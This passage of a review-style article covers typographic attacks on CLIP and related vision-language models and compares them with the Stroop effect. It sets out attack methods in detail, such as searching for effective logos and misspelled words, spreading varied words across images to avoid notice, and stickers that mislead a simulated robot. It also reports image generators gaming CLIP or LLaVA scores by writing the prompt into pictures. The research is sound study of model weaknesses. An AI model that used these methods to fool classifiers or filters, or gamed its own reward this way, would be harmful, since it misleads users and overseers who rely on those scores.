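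Removing text hasn't become standard practice. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that most open replications of CLIP still rely on public web collections, most often LAION's. Better filters have also been hard to find. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested selecting image-text pairs by how informative the text or image is. With a quarter of the pairs, this method beat unfiltered data by five to eight points on ImageNet, but it did not beat filtering by CLIP score.

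Another approach is to replace the captions. *TuringViT* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops low-quality images, generates several new captions for each remaining one and checks them against the picture. A caption such as "a white tube on a shelf" would give a model no reason to read the tube. But the pipeline also favours captions that fit only one image, and if four tubes differ only in the printed name, a caption has to include that name to fit just one of them. Whether generated captions reduce the reward for reading therefore depends on how often the captioning model copies text from the image.

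Small-scale tests of a new selection method are unlikely to reveal this side effect. The 2025 filtering experiments used DataComp's smallest scale, which trains a model on 12.8 million samples, far fewer than the roughly 200 million after which Park and colleagues saw models begin to read. A filter could do well in such a test and still produce a model that follows written labels when trained at full length.

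## What goes wrong in search and labelling systems built on CLIP?

A photo search engine compares a query with every picture in its collection. Other programs tag pictures or score the output of an image generator. Nobody checks the individual comparisons, tags or scores, so when writing in a picture raises its similarity to the wrong text, the only sign may be an odd search result.

The evidence for such failures comes from laboratory studies of public models, benchmark tasks and systems that researchers assembled themselves. None of the studies discussed below documents a written label misleading a product in public use. This is only weak evidence that deployed products are safe, because a user who gets an odd result has little reason to suspect a word in the picture and may never report it.

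### Searching with words

Text-to-image search reverses zero-shot classification by comparing one text with many pictures and sorting the pictures by cosine similarity. *INQUIRE* (2024), a benchmark for searching nature photographs, explains that models such as CLIP suit this task because the system can compute every picture's embedding in advance. Each query then requires only one new embedding. But if a misleading word has shifted a picture's stored embedding, every later search uses the shifted version.

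Suppose someone searches a collection of four pictures for "espresso machine". The cosines are invented:

| Picture | Cosine without the writing | Cosine with the writing | Rank with the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkboard that says "espresso machine" | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Toaster with a note that says "espresso machine" | 0.22 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Espresso machine, no writing | 0.29 | 0.29 | 3 |
| Kettle, no writing | 0.23 | 0.23 | 4 |

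Without the writing, the real machine would rank first. Researchers often measure search by recall at $k$, the share of queries for which the right picture is among the first $k$ results. Here the writing lowers recall at 1 from 100% to 0% but leaves recall at 3 unchanged. The softmax doesn't matter because only the order counts, so a lead of 0.001 would have been enough.

A classifier's accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how the attack affects search. Suppose the toaster's cosine is 0.32 with "toaster" and 0.30 with "espresso machine". At a scale of 100, a classifier choosing between the two labels would give "toaster" 88%, so the attack would count as a failure. But a search for "espresso machine" ignores the picture's cosine with "toaster", so the attack succeeds if the note lifts the toaster above the other pictures in the ranking. That could be harder than fooling a classifier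 if the collection has a thousand good photographs of espresso machines.

Dadas (2023), in *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1*, describes a competition system that had to pick which of ten pictures best fitted a short phrase, such as "andromeda tree". For "blue mood", CLIP gave the highest score to a picture of the word "blue" on a blue background. Dadas observed that CLIP tended to favour pictures containing a word from the phrase, but he did not report how often this happened, and the blue background also fitted the query.

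His system already had a correction for pictures that match too many phrases. It subtracted a penalty $p(x)$ from the cosine similarity between phrase $c$ and picture $x$:

$$\text{score}(c,x)=\cos(c,x)-p(x)$$

The penalty grows with the picture's average similarity to all the phrases in the dataset. The penalty helped slightly, since removing it lowered accuracy on the English phrases from 77.97% to 76.89%. But it probably does little against a picture of the word "blue", which would score unusually high only for the few phrases that contain "blue" or something close to it.

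Large collections contain many pictures like this. In LAION-2B, Lin and colleagues found that writing was most dominant in the 5% of image-text pairs with the highest similarity. These pairs match pictures with their own captions rather than with search queries, but people often search for the kind of words that captions contain.

*Chaos in the Text* (2026) reports a related bias in systems that search text documents and images together. For questions about presentation slides, it compared the scores of the relevant slide, stored as an image, and an irrelevant text document chosen to be easily mistaken for a relevant one. In all three models tested, the irrelevant text scored higher for most questions. The problem shrank substantially when the relevant document was also stored as text. The experiment tested the format of whole documents, so it doesn't show the effect of a single word in a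 photograph.

The same mistake can be harder to notice in tagging programs. If a program gives a picture every tag whose cosine is at least 0.28, the toaster in the example gets both "toaster" and "espresso machine". Because the correct tag is there, someone spot-checking the tags might not notice the wrong one, but anyone who later searches for the tag "espresso machine" will also get the toaster.

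### Searching with a picture

In image-to-image search, the user supplies a photograph and the system returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the photograph's. Writing in the photograph can determine the results even though the user doesn't type any words.

A simplified model shows how. Suppose the embedding of a labelled object is the sum of an object part and a word part,

$$x=\alpha\,o+\beta\,w,\qquad \alpha^2+\beta^2=1$$

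where $o$ and $w$ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and different objects and different words are also at right angles. Two pictures of the same object with different words then have a cosine of $\alpha^2$, while two different objects with the same word have a cosine of $\beta^2$. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.8$, a search with a mug labelled "taxi" would produce these cosines:

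| Picture in the collection | Cosine with the mug labelled "taxi" |
|---|---|
| Clock labelled "taxi" | 0.64 |
| Mug without a label | 0.60 |
| Mug labelled "pen" | 0.36 |

The clock comes first, even though the collection contains two other mugs. Real embeddings don't divide so neatly, but *Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2024) reports the same pattern in CLIP. When pictures with words added to them were grouped by their embeddings, the groups followed the words and not the objects.

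They also propose a way to remove a known text from an embedding. From a set of pictures and matching texts, they calculate the matrix $\Gamma$ that best predicts an image's embedding from its text's embedding, then subtract the prediction:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_{\text{img}}-\Gamma\,x_{\text{text}}$$

For a generated picture of an ostrich beside a pumpkin, subtracting either "ostrich" or "pumpkin" removed that object's influence on which ImageNet pictures ranked as most similar.

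In this example, subtracting the word "pumpkin" removed a depicted pumpkin, so the method doesn't distinguish a word from the thing it names. A search engine that detected "wine" on a wine bottle and subtracted it would therefore lose much of the evidence that the picture shows wine. Subtracting only words that don't fit the object would work better, but the search engine would have to recognise the object first.

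Nobody seems to have published figures for how far recall falls in either kind of search when someone adds misleading words to the pictures. The classification results make some effect very likely, but they can't show how large it is, which depends on how many good matches the collection already has.

### Scoring generated images

Researchers commonly use the CLIP score to check whether an image generator has drawn what the prompt asked for. A generator can raise this score by drawing the right thing or by writing the prompt into the picture.

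*TikZero* (2025) measures how much the writing contributes in scientific figures. It compares several models that turn a caption into a program for drawing the figure. To test the effect of copied words, the researchers replaced every letter in the finished figures with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "encoder" became "rapbqre", and computed the CLIP scores again. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100:

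| Model | Original figure | Letters replaced | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (32B) | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |

GPT-4o led TikZero+ by 7.6 points on the original figures but by only 1.8 after the letters were replaced, so about three quarters of its lead depended on readable words. The lead may still be deserved, because human judges also thought GPT-4o's figures fitted the captions best, and a scientific figure is supposed to have labels. Figures made by people kept only 50.8% of their score. Replacing the letters also fills a figure with nonsense text, which could itself lower the score, separately from the loss of readable words.

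A comparison with another model, AutomaTikZ v2, gives more reason to worry about picking a generator by its CLIP score. AutomaTikZ v2 scored about 50% higher than TikZero, but the two scored about the same once the letters had changed. Its higher score came mostly from copying words from the caption. Human judges saw a smaller difference in how well the figures fitted the captions. When they compared the figures with the originals, they preferred TikZero's, with an average of −0.02 against −0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1.

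The problem gets worse when a program uses CLIP's score to improve a picture, because the program will find the easiest way to raise the score. When Azuma and Matsui used CLIP to steer an image generator, it wrote prompts such as "corn" into the pictures, as Materzyńska and colleagues' generator had done with "peas". When Azuma and Matsui put their learned token in front of the prompt, the pictures still showed the right things, but the writing in them became nonsense.

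*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a similar result from training the generator itself. The researchers rewarded it for pictures that matched prompts asking for a certain number of animals, using the chat model LLaVA rather than CLIP to score the match. Through these rewards, the generator learned a typographic attack. It wrote something like the requested number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

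### Logos and misspelled words

An operator might try to protect a labelling system by rejecting pictures that contain one of its class names. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, show why this wouldn't be enough. They looked for other text, and for graphics such as logos, that push a model towards a chosen answer:

1. They used CLIP to search Conceptual 12M for graphics and text, which gave about 87,000 items. They sorted these into text, graphics with text and graphics without text, and dropped any text that exactly matched a class name.
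2. They pasted each item at random places onto pictures from the wrong classes, using only ten pictures per class, and counted how often the model switched to the target class.
3. They kept the most effective items and looked for the best position for each. The top middle of the picture usually worked best, perhaps because web images often have headlines or watermarks there.

They then tested the items on new pictures, at about a tenth of the picture's size. The tasks were to recognise gender, age group, smiling, aircraft type and country. To rule out the possibility that an item worked by covering something important, they also masked the same area $l$ and required the model to get the masked picture right. With $f$ as the model, $c$ as the true class and $c^*$ as the target, the attack success rate over $N$ pictures is

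$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{\text{item}})=c^*\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{\text{masked }l})=c\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The highest rates reached 90%. Text worked best, followed by graphics with text and then graphics alone. Combining text with a graphic brought the rate close to 100% in some cases. OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable model, and SigLIP was moderately less so.

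These rates are for the most effective items in a search of 87,000, so an ordinary logo in a product photograph will usually have a much smaller effect. Some tasks also had only two possible answers, so the model's answer was easier to switch to the target than it would be with a thousand.

Many of the successful texts were close to the class names. Some resembled the target in spelling, such as "Senors" for "senior", "KORA" for South Korea and "BING" for Boeing. Others were related in meaning, such as "Retirement" for "senior" and "K-POP" for South Korea. The effective graphics without text included brown logos for "brown hair" and red-and-white designs for Japan. A filter that compares text with a list of class names would miss all of these, and a text detector would also miss the graphics without text.

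Items that worked on one model often worked on others, so an attacker could find them using a public model and then use them against a model they can't access. Transfer to SigLIP was weakest.

Qraitem and colleagues tried to defend against these attacks by describing the added item in the text, with prompts such as "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". This lowered the attacks' success rates by up to 15% and helped least against graphics without text. It is also poorly suited to search, where systems store image embeddings so that they can compare one text embedding with the whole collection. This defence needs a different text for every picture with writing or a logo in it.

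A search engine could apply such checks only to its first few results. *INQUIRE* describes a common two-stage design in which CLIP finds the best candidates, then a slower multimodal model judges whether each image shows what the query describes and reorders them. This could move the labelled toaster down the results. But if the second model uses a CLIP encoder, the note may mislead it too. Reordering also can't bring back an espresso machine that the first stage left out.

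### A different word for every picture

If an attacker tries to get many pictures past an automatic system by putting the word "pizza" on all of them, a person or program watching the uploads may notice the pattern. Blocking all pictures with text isn't practical, because so many harmless ones contain it. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) therefore studies how well an attack works if it never uses the same word twice.

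The model was an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The researchers took 579 one-word ImageNet class names as attack words and drew 579 pictures from different classes, all of which the model classified correctly without added text. They repeated the draw five times. The researchers wrote each word eight times on its picture, at the positions from OpenAI's 2021 experiment, and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, even if it wasn't the attack word.

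The baseline assigned words to pictures at random. The best method took the pictures one at a time and gave each the unused word whose embedding was closest to the picture's own, excluding its correct name. The paper reports that this raised the success rate by 21% over random assignment, but doesn't make clear whether that means percentage points. Giving the most effective words overall to the pictures the model classified most confidently did hardly better than random assignment. So a word's similarity to its picture mattered more than its overall effectiveness.

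This makes sense, because a word for a class that is already a close second only has to make up a small difference. The method paired a dragonfly with "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, and a baseball with "ballplayer". Some matches reflected quirks of the model instead, such as "sidewinder", a snake, for a pizza. The similarity that helps the attack also limits it, because the wrong answers will often be close to the right ones. Mistaking a dragonfly for a butterfly may do little harm in a photo library, although a similar confusion between two road signs could be serious.

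Allowing a word to be repeated up to ten times across the set raised success rates further, but it also risks creating an obvious pattern. Even without that repetition, anyone who opens a single picture can see the attack, because the same yellow word is written on it eight times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the set as a whole looks less suspicious.

This way of choosing attack words also worked on InstructBLIP, a chat model with a similar image encoder. Researchers wrote a word once above each picture and asked the model to choose between the object and the attack word. Random words lowered its accuracy from 62% to 49%, and words chosen by similarity lowered it from 63% to 39%.

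Wang and colleagues chose this setting because researchers have used CLIP to detect hateful content, fake news and illegal outdoor advertising. A content filter that relies on CLIP embeddings is also sensitive to writing in images. But the experiments used ordinary ImageNet pictures and did not test such a filter, so they don't show how often one would fail.

### A robot that picks up the label

A wrong match can make a household robot pick up the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested this in a simulation of furnished homes, where a robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place.

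The original robot software used an object detector that doesn't respond to written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP. The detector still located the objects, but CLIP then compared a cropped picture of each one with the name of the goal, in effect running a text-to-image search over the objects in the room. If the best match had a cosine similarity above 0.28, the robot treated that object as the goal and saved its position in a map.

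The researchers placed a sticker with the goal object's name on a surface along the robot's expected route, closer to its starting point than the real object was. The robot failed most of the 1,199 available tasks even without a sticker, so they used only the 59 in which it had previously completed every step or failed only when putting the object down.

The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). In 37 of these it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker. It delivered the wrong item in seven cases, and in the other 33 it carried the item to the destination but failed to put it down. The sticker made no difference in the remaining 19 tasks, which Iranmanesh and Liu attribute to poor viewing angles or objects in the way.

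The rate comes from a set-up that favoured the attacker. Iranmanesh and Liu stress that they didn't control the robot's viewing angle, but they did place the stickers where the robot would see them first, at a suitable height and facing its route. They don't report tests with blank stickers or unrelated words. Still, the robot treated the sticker itself as the goal so often that the goal's name on it is the most likely cause.

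Raising the threshold wouldn't help. Without stickers, the wrong objects had cosines between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right ones between 0.28 and 0.30, so a stricter threshold would soon exclude the real goal. Comparing a sticker and the real object with the same text doesn't prevent the sticker from scoring much higher, because the images are different, though Iranmanesh and Liu argue that it does. If the robot's version of CLIP matches pictures of words with the words as closely as OpenAI's model did for Lin and colleagues (0.317 on average), a higher threshold could reject every real object and still accept a clearly visible sticker.

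The robot's map preserved the error, much as a stored embedding does in a search engine. Sometimes the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then returned to pick it up without checking again. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest running CLIP once more just before the robot grasps anything, or requiring several views before the map accepts a label. They didn't test either idea, and both could fail because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for it, so running the same model again would probably give the same answer. They also propose using a text detector and treating any match that contains printed words as unconfirmed. This addresses the cause more directly, but the robot would then need another way to confirm objects that really have their names printed on them.

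## How far does the comparison with the Stroop effect hold?

Goh and colleagues closed their 2021 article by comparing CLIP with people, who also make more mistakes, and respond more slowly, when a picture has the wrong label. The best-known example is the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a printed word if the word names a different colour. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1930s and know a good deal about what strengthens or weakens it. If misleading words affect CLIP in the same way, those findings should predict how typographic attacks behave.

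### What Stroop measured

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, gave students sheets of 100 colour words in conflicting inks, such as "red" in blue. One group read the words aloud and another named the inks. For comparison, the readers also read the words in black, and the others named the colours of plain squares. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, reports his own repetition of both experiments. The table gives average times for 100 items:

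| Task | People | Without conflict | With conflict | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading words, Stroop | 70 | 41.0 s | 43.3 s | 2.3 s (6%) |
| Reading words, MacLeod | 50 | 41.2 s | 41.6 s | 0.4 s (1%) |
| Naming colours, Stroop | 100 | 63.3 s | 110.3 s | 47.0 s (74%) |
| Naming colours, MacLeod | 40 | 59.8 s | 102.3 s | 42.5 s (71%) |

People took almost half a second longer to name each colour when the word conflicted with it, but a conflicting colour hardly affected how fast they read. Stroop attributed this to training. People have learned to respond to a printed word only by reading it, but they may respond to a colour by admiring it, naming it, reaching for it or avoiding it.

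He also had 32 students practise naming the ink colours of conflicting words for eight days. At first the words delayed them by about 21 seconds on a sheet of 50, and by the end by only about 8 (differences calculated from his averages). The practice also slowed their reading of such words. They read 50 words in conflicting ink in 19.4 seconds before the practice and 34.8 seconds after it, though a day later their time had fallen to 22.0 seconds.

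### Words printed on pictures

An apple with a note on it has more in common with a related task, picture-word interference. People name a drawing more slowly if it has the wrong word printed on it, whereas a wrong picture hardly slows their reading of a word. Pictures give researchers a much wider choice of words than a handful of colours does, and MacLeod reviews experiments in which the choice mattered:

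- A word from the same category as the pictured thing, such as "ankle" on a hand, delays people more than an unrelated word.
- A word that is merely associated with it, such as "cheese" on a mouse, doesn't.
- Nonsense words cause less delay than real words, and unpronounceable nonsense causes less than the pronounceable kind.
- A word that looks like the picture's name, such as "bomb" on a comb, interferes less.
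- The correct word speeds up naming.

The last of these has a clear counterpart in CLIP, whose accuracy also rose when Fort added stickers with the right names. But MacLeod warns that researchers had not yet established how closely the picture and colour tasks are related. A model could therefore resemble people on one task but not the other.

### Coloured words and contrastive models

Goh and colleagues had CLIP classify coloured words by their ink and reported a very high error rate. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, ran a much larger version of the test. When the words were on white backgrounds, CLIP gave the ink colour for 16.7% of the images and the written colour for 81.1%. When the background was a third colour, CLIP gave the ink colour for only 2.4% of the images, the background colour for 38.0% and the written colour for 59.5%. CLIP can recognise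 colours, since it gave the right one 93% of the time for a plain coloured shape on a black, white or grey background.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also tested reading in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. They printed ten colour words in each of ten inks, so word and ink matched in 10 images and conflicted in 90. The candidate captions were sentences such as "The text says red" for reading and "The text is written in red color" for ink. Random guessing would score 10%.

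| Model | Task | Matching ink | Conflicting ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Read the word | 100% | 97.8% |
| CLIP | Name the ink | 100% | 20.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Read the word | 100% | 100% |
| SigLIP 2 | Name the ink | 100% | 5–6% |

This looks like Stroop's asymmetry, since the word severely impairs naming the ink colour, while the ink colour barely affects reading the word. But a model that always answered with the written colour, regardless of the candidates, would produce the same table, so the high reading scores don't show that CLIP treats reading and colour naming as different tasks.

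CLIP's answers depended on whether it could read the word. As Teker and colleagues lowered the contrast between the letters and the background, CLIP went from naming the ink colour in 12% of images where word and ink conflicted to naming it in 32%, and in 100% when the letters disappeared. With nonsense such as "GREL" or "GRIV" in place of "green", CLIP named the ink colour 78% of the time. People may be more easily misled by fragments, since one experiment in MacLeod's review found that the first three letters of a colour word delayed them as much as the whole word did. The comparison is loose, though, because "gre", unlike "GREL", could pass for an abbreviation.

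There is a catch in testing CLIP this way. The sentence "The text is written in red color" contains the word "red", so a picture of the word "red" in blue ink may match it by spelling alone, even if the embedding also represents the blue perfectly well. Teker and colleagues therefore also examined CLIP's image embeddings. They computed the dissimilarity

$$d(i,j)=1-\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

for pairs of plain colours, pairs of grey words and pairs of coloured words. Adding words to colours pushed the embeddings apart much more than adding colours to words did. So the imbalance is already present in the image encoder, before any candidate sentence comes in.

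They then edited the embeddings to swap one written word for another, for example by subtracting the average pattern for images containing the word "red" and adding the one for "blue". The edited embedding fit the new word better than the old one in every case, with an average lead of 0.093 in cosine similarity, or odds of about 11,000 to 1 at the usual scale of 100. The same edit for ink colours worked in only 37% of cases and had almost no effect on average. The patterns for ink were about half as strong as those for words, and very similar to one another. This resembles Stroop's idea that people's associations with words are stronger than those with colours, although Teker and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may miss colour information that CLIP spreads more widely over the embedding.

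### Errors where people slow down

Teker and colleagues describe the models' preference for the word as "similar to humans", but only its direction is similar. Stroop told his students to correct their mistakes, and 59% of them left an average of 2.6 errors uncorrected in 200 answers. Uncorrected errors therefore made up less than 1% of all answers, compared with an error rate of 80% for CLIP on the conflicting images. The conflict slowed the students down, but they nearly always ended up with the right colour.

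Goh and colleagues pointed out that CLIP can't slow down to compensate for a harder task. Its image encoder runs through the same layers for every picture, and nothing in it checks the answer and tries again. The closest thing to a delay would be a smaller margin between the right answer's score and the next highest. When a model correctly names a clock with "taxi" written next to it, the word has probably still reduced the margin of "clock" over "taxi", but accuracy doesn't measure this. Comparing those margins with people's naming times for the same pictures would test the analogy better than comparing the model's errors with people's delays.

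People are more like CLIP when they have to answer very quickly. Their accuracy on conflicting items can then drop below chance, and it recovers with more time, according to the research that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to match in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*. SigLIP 2's accuracy of 5–6% is also below chance, as were the scores of eight OpenAI models when they had to choose between the object and the attack word in *SCAM*. A contrastive model may be comparable to a person who has to answer at once, except that it can't use extra time.

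### Does the meaning of the word matter?

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, tested CLIP for the semantic effects of picture-word interference. They used 274 natural pictures from two brain-imaging datasets and 150 words, of which 12 named broad categories such as "animal" and 138 named specific things such as "dog". They put each word on each picture in red letters with a white outline, which gave 41,100 images. CLIP then classified each image using either the broad or the specific words as candidate labels.

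Their main measure was how often adding the word changed CLIP's answer. The results for ViT-B/32 were:

| Candidate labels | Word on the picture | Answer changed | Changed answers that fit the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Specific | Specific | 74.0% | 93.5% |
| Specific | Broad | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Broad | Specific | 28.3% | 36.3% |

In the first two rows, the written word was always among the candidates, and CLIP usually chose it. In the other two rows, the word was never a candidate, so an answer could match it only in meaning, for example if "dog" written on a picture produced "animal". Some of these matches must be accidental, but Lemesle and colleagues don't report how many to expect by chance. Answers changed more often when CLIP had been less confident about the picture without the word. Five other CLIP encoders, four of them ResNets, gave similar results.

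In a smaller test that included nonsense words, the word "animal" changed CLIP's answer for 58% of the pictures, the pronounceable nonsense words "atipol" and "alipil" for 27% and 28%, and the unpronounceable "mzwxnmsczp" for 18%. The order is the same as in people, although the test used only four strings of letters. The results also suggest that red letters across the middle of a picture change some answers regardless of what they mean. This effect could account for much of the 28.3% in the last row of the table.

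The main test of the analogy was whether related words interfere more. For each image, Lemesle and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the added word was to CLIP's answer without it. They used Word2Vec, an older model that turns words into vectors based on the contexts in which they occur. If CLIP were like people, the words that changed its answer should have been closer in meaning to the original answer than the words that didn't. Both groups were about equally close in all four conditions and for all six encoders. Similarity in spelling made no visible difference either, whereas people have less trouble naming a picture of a comb when the word on it is spelled similarly, like "bomb". MacLeod cites the suggestion that such a word makes the picture's name easier to retrieve, but CLIP doesn't have to retrieve a name because it is given the candidates.

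Lemesle and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder has no shared representation for the written word "dog" and a pictured dog. They support this by comparing embeddings for 156 of the pictures. Without words, pictures of the same broad category formed clusters, as they did in two classifiers trained without captions. When every picture had "animal" written on it, all the embeddings moved closer together, but the clusters remained and the pictures of animals were not affected more than the rest. The word "person" had much the same effect.

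This is what the simplified model from the discussion of image search would predict for a word unrelated to the pictures. If $x_i=\alpha o_i+\beta w$, where the word part $w$ is at right angles to every picture part $o_i$ and $\alpha^2+\beta^2=1$, then

$$1-\cos(x_i,x_j)=\alpha^2\left(1-\cos(o_i,o_j)\right)$$

and every dissimilarity shrinks by the same factor. But a weak link between word and pictures would look nearly the same. Suppose that $\alpha^2=\beta^2=0.5$ and that two animals have a dissimilarity of 0.40 without the word. An unrelated word would lower it to 0.20, and a word with a cosine of 0.1 to each animal would lower it to 0.18. Lemesle and colleagues also compared plain pictures with labelled ones and found no special similarity between plain animals and pictures labelled "animal", which makes a strong link unlikely. A weak one would agree with Materzyńska and colleagues' limited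 success in matching photographs to pictures of their written names.

The choice of Word2Vec is a more serious problem. Word2Vec rates words as similar if they occur in similar contexts, whether they belong to the same category or are just associated, like "cheese" and "mouse". In people, only a shared category increases interference, so a measure that mixes the two could hide a real effect.

When Wang, Zhao and Larson measured similarity with CLIP's own embeddings, they did find that words closer to the picture interfered more, probably because a class that resembles the picture already scores high without the added word. Lemesle and colleagues describe a comparable theory of the human effect, in which the picture and the word both activate related meanings, and people have more trouble choosing between two that are close. The prediction that related words interfere more failed in the test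 designed for it, but a later experiment with a different measure supports it, at least for words that CLIP already scores as similar to the picture.

### Following an instruction

People told to ignore the word can't do so completely. MacLeod observes in *The Stroop Effect* that the word still interferes, and that it interferes more when it is more relevant to the task. But the instruction determines which answer people give. Someone looking at "red" in blue ink can read the word or name the ink on request, and will rarely mix up the two.

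CLIP's image encoder receives no request, so it computes the same embedding whatever the candidate sentences describe. The sentences can only pick out different parts of that embedding, and this may achieve little. In Arias and colleagues' results, CLIP's answer was the background colour for 38.0% of the images when the sentences described the colour of the letters, and for 38.6% when they described the background itself. Lemesle and colleagues found a slightly larger effect. When both words and candidates were specific, sentences that referred to the picture behind the word lowered the rate of changed answers from 74% to between 63% and 70%.

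Chat models differ from CLIP because their language model processes the question together with the image. Teker and colleagues asked six of them, "What color is the word in this image?" On images where the word and the ink colour conflicted, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, InstructBLIP named it for 29% and LLaVA for 54%. BLIP-2 mentioned both colours in 31% of its answers. The question is deliberately ambiguous, so a model that answers "red" for the word "red" in blue ink hasn't clearly failed.

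Clearer wording greatly improved Qwen2-VL's accuracy in naming the ink colour, which ranged from 24% to 97% depending on the prompt. The model scored 31% when asked to ignore the written word and 60% when asked a shorter question that didn't mention ignoring anything. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word draws the model's attention to it, but the two prompts differed in other ways too. A person's answers would hardly vary this much between two ways of asking for the ink colour.

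Wang and colleagues tested 47 chat models on Stroop tasks and on other conflicts, including photographs of objects with a wrong name written on them. For each photograph, they made a version with the right name in the same style and place. The models were less accurate when word and object conflicted, but larger models generally handled the conflict better. The researchers treat a model's size as the counterpart of a person's thinking time. That comparison doesn't carry over to contrastive models, because larger encoders were not consistently more resistant to typographic attacks in *SCAM*.

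### Practice in reading

The comparison holds best for the cause of the effect. If Stroop was right that the interference comes from training, people who can't read should show little of it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a 2026 paper on language and perception, reports that this is true of young children, and that the effect grows as reading becomes automatic. Contrastive models show a similar pattern, since the handwritten words in *SCAM* barely affected the weakly trained ones.

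Researchers can also train a model without showing it any writing, an experiment they could not ethically do with children. Cao and colleagues came close to this by training a model on images without detectable writing, and a wrong word then had almost no effect on it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of readers with non-readers, who also differ in age and schooling.

Even in people, practice may not fully explain the Stroop effect. MacLeod reviews the two leading theories, that people read words faster than they name colours and that reading is automatic, and finds fault with both. He considers theories in which people process the word and the colour in parallel more promising. These also suit CLIP better than the speed theory does, because its encoder processes the word and the object in the same pass, so neither can finish first.

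Stroop's students also learned to resist the word, though not completely, by practising on conflicting items. Fine-tuning on mislabelled pictures has had a similar result in CLIP. The patched encoder that Azuma and Matsui tested was less affected by added words than the original, but was still affected. The practice also made reading temporarily harder for the students. Researchers could test whether patching has the same side effect by checking how well the patched encoder still matches pictures of words with their spellings.

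## Is it an error to read the label?

It isn't obvious that "iPod" was a wrong answer for the labelled apple, and people have disagreed about it since 2021. Stroop's students knew which answers counted as mistakes because he had told them to name the ink, but CLIP gets no such instruction. A program compares the photograph with a list of captions, and this list left out the caption most people would have written, one that mentions both the apple and the label.

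Most researchers in this field take the object as the right answer without arguing for it. *SCAM* calls answers that follow a misleading note misclassifications, and Noever and Noever call them "false or absurd". Liu and colleagues build the judgement into their notation. They write $y_{\text{img}}$ for the "true semantic label" of a picture $x$, and $T(x,y_{\text{text}})$ for the same picture with a distracting word on it. A model $F$ is vulnerable if

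$$P\left(F(T(x,y_{\text{text}}))=y_{\text{text}}\right)\gg P\left(F(T(x,y_{\text{text}}))=y_{\text{img}}\right)$$

that is, if it answers with the word far more often than with the object. Their own undefended encoders don't meet this definition on the ImageNet pictures with neon signs and billboards, where they named the object in 55% to 62% of cases and the word in 31% to 37%. The larger problem is that the notation makes the object "true" whatever the user wanted to find out.

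Noever and Noever mention uses in which the model should classify an image by its writing, such as checking for watermarks or protecting trademarks. If a company wants every picture that contains its product's name, "iPod" is the right answer for the apple labelled "iPod". Reading also helped in one of their tests, on the Hawaiian Airlines logo, which shows a flower but no aircraft. CLIP chose a class related to planes when the logo included the airline's name, but without the name it didn't even recognise the flower.

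### The 2021 exchange

In issue 142 of his weekly Alignment Newsletter (2021), DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah objected to OpenAI's presentation of the attack because he thought the phrase "typographic adversarial attack" suggested that CLIP was making an elementary mistake. The model had to complete a caption such as "an image of ..." with one of the ImageNet class names, and none of those names describes an apple with a piece of paper on it. Shah thought it quite possible that CLIP "knows" what is in the picture and still selects "iPod". He warned only against claiming that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod".

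The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the question was already settled. He considered these attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible", because CLIP can distinguish an object from its label, and he counted its ability to read as a strength. He added that one-word class names are often poor prompts. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" is a dog breed in one of the datasets OpenAI used to test CLIP.

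Branwen also linked to demonstrations in a Twitter thread and a YouTube video, which persuaded Shah. He wrote in a draft summary for his next issue that better prompts significantly reduce these mistakes, and that CLIP therefore does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. The summary doesn't give the number of pictures used in the demonstrations or how often the better prompts worked, so it is evidence that a richer list of candidates can change the answer, but not that it usually does.

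The short list doesn't fully excuse the original answer either. If the task was to pick the most accurate description available, CLIP should have picked "a photo of an apple", which is incomplete but true, over "a photo of an iPod", which is false.

The defence is stronger if the task was to pick the caption most likely to accompany such a picture on the web, which is closer to what contrastive training rewards. The loss doesn't depend on whether a caption is true. Maini and colleagues found that the text in web images usually fits the caption, so a caption that agrees with the writing is often a good guess. The wording of the candidate captions also matters, because "iPod" would be a fair tag for a picture containing that word, but "a photo of an iPod" is accurate only if an iPod was in front of the camera.

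### Does the longer caption show that CLIP "knows"?

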